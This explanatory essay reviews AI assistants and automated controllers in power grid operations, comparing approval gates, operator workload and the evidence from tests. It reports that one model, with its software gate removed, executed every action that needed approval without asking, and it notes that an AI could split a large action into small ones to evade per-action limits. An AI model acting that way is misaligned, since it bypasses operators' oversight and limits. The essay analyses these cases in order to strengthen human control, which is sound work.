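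*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes a system at RTE in which the user steps in earlier. A planning agent breaks a request into steps, and the user validates the plan before other agents carry it out. The system asks the user to validate again when the study enters a new round of actions. It can also export the study as a script so a colleague can repeat it. The agents do grid studies and don't control live equipment, so a slow answer from the user only delays the study.

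Large studies produce more results than a language model can process at once. RTE's software therefore groups results or filters out limit violations it classifies as unimportant. The user can retrieve the details, but she first has to suspect that something is missing.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) gives the most precise account of approval. It describes an assistant that works on a model of the Greek transmission network. The language model can only propose using one of nine permitted tools, and a separate layer of ordinary software checks every proposal. Three of the tools need an operator's approval, for which the layer issues a single-use token. The token is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of inputs, and expires after 300 seconds by default. The language model can't put its own numbers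 into an answer. It inserts a label, which the layer replaces with the result from the grid software, including the unit and the time.

If nobody approves a request within the 300 seconds, the action does not run. That is harmless here because the three tools only simulate line failures and start forecasts, but it would not be if a company used the same approval step for live switching. The 300 seconds also include the time a request waits for the operator, so if a proper check takes four minutes, she has to begin within one minute.

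### What the tests measured

Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks five times each, for 590 runs. The assistant completed 93.7% of them, and the layer's rules held in every run, including those in which the testers tried to trick the model. They also tested four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs, and again recorded no violations. When they removed the layer, the same model executed all 45 actions that needed approval without asking for it, and only 39% of its answers had numbers that the grid software supported.

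This is good evidence that the gate works, but not evidence about operators, because test software gave the approvals in place of an operator. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the assistant asked to simulate the loss of one line although the user had asked for two. The gate correctly held these requests, but a person would have noticed the missing line only by comparing them with the original question.

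The assistant also chose the wrong tool or inputs in 11 of 310 runs (3.5%). For example, it retrieved a forecast of generation instead of demand, or simulated the neighbouring hour. Every number in those answers was genuine, so the operator would have received a correct answer to a different question. Each answer names its source and time, which gives her a chance to notice the error. The researchers' next study examines whether operators do notice.

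Suppose an operator receives 20 such answers an hour. At 3.5%, about one answer every 86 minutes would be wrong. If she caught 60% of them, one would get past her roughly every three and a half hours. (The main model in the trial was fairly small, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. The tasks were also short and came from templates, which real questions don't.)

The evidence for the other assistants is weaker. Argonne tested GridMind's accuracy, speed and reliability on standard grid models, using several language models from 2025. It reports consistently correct results but doesn't mention any operators taking part. Picault and Goubet report that their agent completed a study of line failures on standard test grids and on full-size French ones. They plan numerical benchmarks and user studies.

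Mylonas and colleagues also compared seven earlier grid systems. They found a described procedure for human validation in only one, eGridGPT, and even there they found no step that blocks an action until a person approves it. The other six may still have such a procedure, but a reviewer can't assume that a system has an approval step just because its developers call it an assistant.

A small test with operators can be useful. The earlier trial had only one participant, but it revealed a problem with substation names that no accuracy score on a benchmark grid would have shown.

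### Genie, an assistant in daily use

The California grid operator, CAISO, also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives over 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or 3.4 minutes per request.

CAISO now uses Genie, a set of AI agents, to prepare reviews of outage requests. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes one agent that analyses the next day's requests every night. It checks how each outage is modelled and how it would affect the market, compares it with past outages, and flags anything unusual. The agent finishes more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Another agent answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Reviewers see the evidence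 and keep final authority.

Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built Genie with CAISO, so his account also promotes the product. But the design suits people well, because the software runs overnight, the reviewers read its analysis during the day, and most requests can wait a few hours for an answer.

The speed of the nightly analysis doesn't show how much checking remains. Suppose Genie flags 100 of 700 requests. If reviewers spend the usual 3.4 minutes on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the others, the work would take about 11 hours instead of 40, but that saving would depend on the 600 unflagged requests being sound. Khuhro doesn't report how much review time Genie has saved or how many problems it has missed.

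When someone at the panel discussion he describes asked how to test for missed problems, the panel recommended comparing the AI with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. The comparison is the better safeguard, because reviewers look least closely at the requests the AI has passed. CAISO could also have analysts review a few unflagged requests every day without seeing Genie's analysis. The third agent's alerts need attention too, since they add to the alarms operators already receive.

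### The Genesis Mission's faster decisions

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme that aims to use AI to double the country's research productivity. The Department of Energy selected its first projects, nearly 300 in all, in July (DOE, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes funding for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

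The grid projects described in most detail are for planning. One helps developers correct their applications to connect to the grid, 80% to 90% of which are deficient, according to POWER Magazine. Another has $14.2 million over three years to build a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. That is more than 11,000 scenarios a second. People can choose the scenarios and the criteria for a good result, but can look at only a tiny share of the results.

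DOE's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* gives the programme's target for the grid as making decisions 20 to 100 times faster. It isn't clear whether this includes the time a person needs. Suppose a decision now takes 20 minutes of analysis and four minutes of human checking. If the analysis becomes 100 times faster, it takes 12 seconds, and the whole decision takes 4.2 minutes, which is less than six times faster than before. Even if the analysis took no time, the decision would be only six times faster. Making the whole decision 20 times faster would leave 72 seconds for both the analysis and the human check.

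A proposal's claim about speed can depend on how quickly operators can check decisions. If a company promises both decisions in one minute and a careful human check, the reviewer should ask it to demonstrate the two together.

### Controllers that act without asking

Grids have long used automatic controllers that act without step-by-step human approval. Automatic generation control, for example, recalculates at least 600 times an hour, and operators oversee it by setting schedules and making corrections by hand.

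RTE's zone controllers apply a similar principle to overloaded lines. Each one manages a small part of the regional network and can act only on the equipment there. When a line approaches its limit, the controller can reduce the output of local wind and solar farms or use a battery, without waiting for an operator. It calculates its actions from a model of the zone instead of learning them from data. RTE's staff do most of their oversight when they decide what the controller may use and set the limits on its actions.

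Some researchers want to give this kind of authority to learned models. The method in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) trains a controller by trial and error to solve optimal power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and flows within limits. A language model grades the controller's steps based on the state of the grid, the action and the outcome, so the grade comes too late to prevent the action.

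The language model grades only some of the steps, and the last valid grade stands until the next one. If a controller acted once a minute and received a grade every tenth step, a grade could be nine minutes old. Humans do the calibration instead of approving each setting. This is probably more realistic, since a real-time controller acts too often for a person to approve every step. But on a live grid, neither calibration nor grading would stop a bad action in time, so the grid would still need fixed limits on a separate device.

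Kroposki, of the laboratory behind eGridGPT, lists "fully automated" orchestration of eGridGPT and its digital twin as the next step, and wants future control rooms to automate more, especially in emergencies. Full automation may mean only that the software will run its simulations without prompting. If it also means sending commands to equipment, the yes-or-no questions would disappear in emergencies, which are the hardest conditions to test.

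The systems differ widely in what they ask of people:

| System | Authority | Human role | Time to respond | Workload | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eGridGPT and its alarm tool | Recommends, and asks before acting | Answers yes or no | None given | Floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, with no figure for questions | Worked example |
| GridMind | Recommends | Asks questions and decides | None given | None given | Accuracy on standard grid models, with no operators mentioned |
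| RTE's study agents | Run studies after approval | Validates the plan and new rounds | Studies can wait | None given | First technical tests, with user studies planned |
| Greek network assistant | Runs some simulations and forecasts after approval | Approves or ignores each request | 300 seconds, then the request lapses | None given | 1,416 runs across four models, with software as the operator |
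| Genie | Recommends | Reviews outage requests | Mostly hours | About 700 new requests a day | Daily use, with figures for speed but not for missed problems |
| Genesis grid programme | Depends on the project | Not defined | Target of decisions 20 to 100 times faster | None given | Targets |
| Automatic generation control | Acts without asking | Sets schedules and corrects by hand | Minutes | No approvals | Decades of operation |
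| RTE's zone controllers | Act without asking, each in one zone | Sets limits in advance | None for single actions | No approvals | In operation |
| Learned power-flow controller | Chooses settings itself | Calibrates the method | Grades follow the action | Calibration | Research |

Most of the proposals for assistants don't specify the operator's workload, although assistants depend most on the operator's attention. The automatic controllers avoid this problem because they act without operator approval.

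### Twenty requests an hour

Suppose an AI proposes 20 actions an hour and a proper check of each takes four minutes:

20 × 4 = 80 minutes of checking per hour

One operator can't keep up with 20 requests an hour if each takes four minutes to check. Even if she did nothing else, she would finish only 15 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 40 requests would be waiting, which is 160 minutes of work.

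If the requests arrived every three minutes and expired after five, as in the Greek system, the backlog would disappear from the screen without anyone having dealt with it. The operator could finish at most two out of every three requests, even if she skipped those she had no time for. About seven an hour would lapse, and on a live grid some of those would have been needed.

Two operators would each spend 67% of their time on checks, just under the 70% ceiling. If other duties take 30% of each operator's time, as in the earlier staffing example, three operators would each be busy 74% of the time and four would be busy 63%. Approving the AI's actions would then take four people on duty, which means a total staff of about 20.

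A reviewer can also turn the calculation around to find the time for each check that a staffing plan assumes:

minutes per check = operators × 60 × share of time free for checks / requests per hour

Suppose a company proposes one operator for 20 requests an hour. If she should be busy for at most 70% of her time and other duties take up 30%, she has 40% left for requests. That is 24 minutes an hour, or 72 seconds per request. The company is therefore assuming that she can understand a change to the grid in 72 seconds. This may be true for simple changes, such as a small adjustment to one battery, but it is almost certainly false for rerouting power around a failed line.

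Averages also understate operators' workload in the busiest hours. An AI that proposes 20 actions in an ordinary hour may propose 100 during a storm, and each will take longer to check because the grid is in an unusual state.

### Ways to reduce the load, and what they cost

If the operator samples one action in four, the work drops to 20 minutes an hour, but the other 15 actions each hour go ahead unchecked. The operator is then auditing the AI rather than approving its actions. If 2% of actions are wrong, the AI makes about three errors in the 160 actions of an eight-hour shift, and the operator will probably miss at least two of them.

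Sampling is better at detecting that the AI has got worse. If its error rate rose to 10%, a shift's 40 checks would almost certainly include at least one error, though the operator would still have to recognise it. But by the end of that shift, about 12 bad actions would have gone through unchecked. Checking the riskiest actions first would prevent more harm, but part of the sample should stay random in case the AI is wrong about which ones are risky.

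The AI could group the 20 actions into five plans of four. If each plan takes eight minutes to check, checking them all takes 40 minutes of each hour. The operator also sees how the actions fit together, which she would miss if she approved them one at a time. But she has to accept or reject the whole plan, and one bad action is easier to overlook among three good ones.

Grouping also delays actions. If the AI finds a new action every three minutes, the first one in a group of four waits nine minutes for the last. In the earlier example, where a line trips after ten minutes, this leaves one minute for the check and the remedy. Grouping therefore suits slow work, such as planning tomorrow's outages, and urgent actions have to go to the operator separately.

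The company could set pre-approved limits that let the AI change any power station's output by up to 20 megawatts without asking. If 16 of the 20 actions each hour fall within the limit, the operator checks only the other four, which takes 16 minutes. This saves the most time of the three options and resembles how operators already oversee automatic controllers.

The limits are hard to set. Sixteen changes of 20 megawatts in the same direction add up to 320 megawatts, so the AI needs a limit on the total as well as on each change. Otherwise, it could split one large action into several small ones, even if nobody designed it to do so. A limit that is safe with every line in service may be too high when one is out for repair, so engineers have to recalculate it as the grid changes. The operator also knows less about what the AI has been doing, which makes it harder to take over.

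Pre-approved limits are probably the best choice for frequent small actions, with random sampling to check that the limits still work. Operators should individually approve only actions that are rare, important and slow enough to examine.

### The case for giving AI more authority

Proponents can argue that operators already can't examine everything they are responsible for. John Moura of NERC said operators and generators have to do things "they were never originally designed to do at this scale and pace," according to the American Public Power Association's report on NERC's 2026 review of grid reliability. An analyst at CAISO has 3.4 minutes per outage request. An AI that checks every request imperfectly may well find faults that a hurried analyst would miss, so it is fairer to compare the AI with that analyst than with a perfect one.

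Experienced staff are also scarce, and Picault and Goubet note that expert operators have little time to train newcomers. An assistant could let trainees explore how the grid behaves without first learning every simulation tool, and it could suggest approaches they hadn't considered.

Some events also happen too fast for people to act. In May 2026 NERC published a guideline on very large electricity users, some of which have cut their demand or made it swing rapidly within seconds. Such changes leave operators little or no room to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC reliability guideline signals expanded focus on reliability effects* (2026). Operators also could not have intervened in the last seconds of the Iberian blackout.

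This last argument is a strong reason to use automatic devices, which often don't need a learned model, for events that last seconds. It doesn't justify an AI assistant that waits for approval, because such an assistant is no faster than the operator and can't help in time.

### The case against

Critics doubt that anyone can establish afterwards what an AI did. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions, which would also make it harder for a company to discover through audits that its approvals had become careless. Al-Refai and colleagues say an adequate record requires, among other things, tamper-evident logs, a trace of every tool the agent used, and dated versions of its rules. Inadequate human oversight was a recurring gap in all four fields they surveyed, from power grids to communication networks. They also found mismatches between benchmark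 tests and what operations require.

The more serious objection is that approval can become a formality. A company can have a certified operator, a confirmation button and a complete log, and still give her 72 seconds for a check that takes four minutes. Experiments on overtrust suggest that she may stop checking even when she has time. If something goes wrong, the log records her approval. She is blamed for a decision she had no real chance to examine, while the company can tell its regulator that a person was in control.

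Engineers can largely solve the audit problem. The layer in the Greek system recorded every action, and its checks added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. Nominal approval is harder to fix because better records don't give the operator more time. The company has to reduce the number of requests, add operators, or admit that the AI acts without approval and restrict what it can do. The last option sounds less reassuring but is safer than pretending that someone checks every action.

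### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Which commands can the AI send without asking?** The company should provide a list. "Human in the loop" is not an answer, because it can describe anything from a person who approves every action to one who calibrates the software.
2. **How many requests will an operator get in an hour?** The company should give figures for an ordinary hour and for the worst hour in its simulations.
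3. **How long does a proper check take?** The figure should come from timing operators on realistic cases. Multiplied by the number of requests, it should leave each operator below 70% busy, including her other work.
4. **What can she check without relying on the AI?** She needs at least one measurement or calculation that the AI did not select, filter or summarise.
5. **What happens to the equipment if nobody answers?** Each type of request needs its own answer, since doing nothing may be safe for a forecast and dangerous for an overloaded line.
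6. **Did operators take part in the tests?** If so, the company should report how many planted errors they caught. If software gave the approvals, the tests showed only that the gate works.
7. **What did the tests count as an error?** They should include correct answers to the wrong question, and problems that the AI never raised.
8. **What enforces the limits on actions that need no approval?** It should be a separate device, with a limit on the total as well as on each action, and a named person should review the settings whenever the network changes.
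9. **Can the company reconstruct a decision from last month?** The reviewer should pick the decision and watch the staff retrieve what the AI read, what it did, who approved it and how long that person took.
10. **Which result would make the company reduce the AI's authority?** It should name a number, such as a share of planted errors missed or requests lapsed, before the system goes live.
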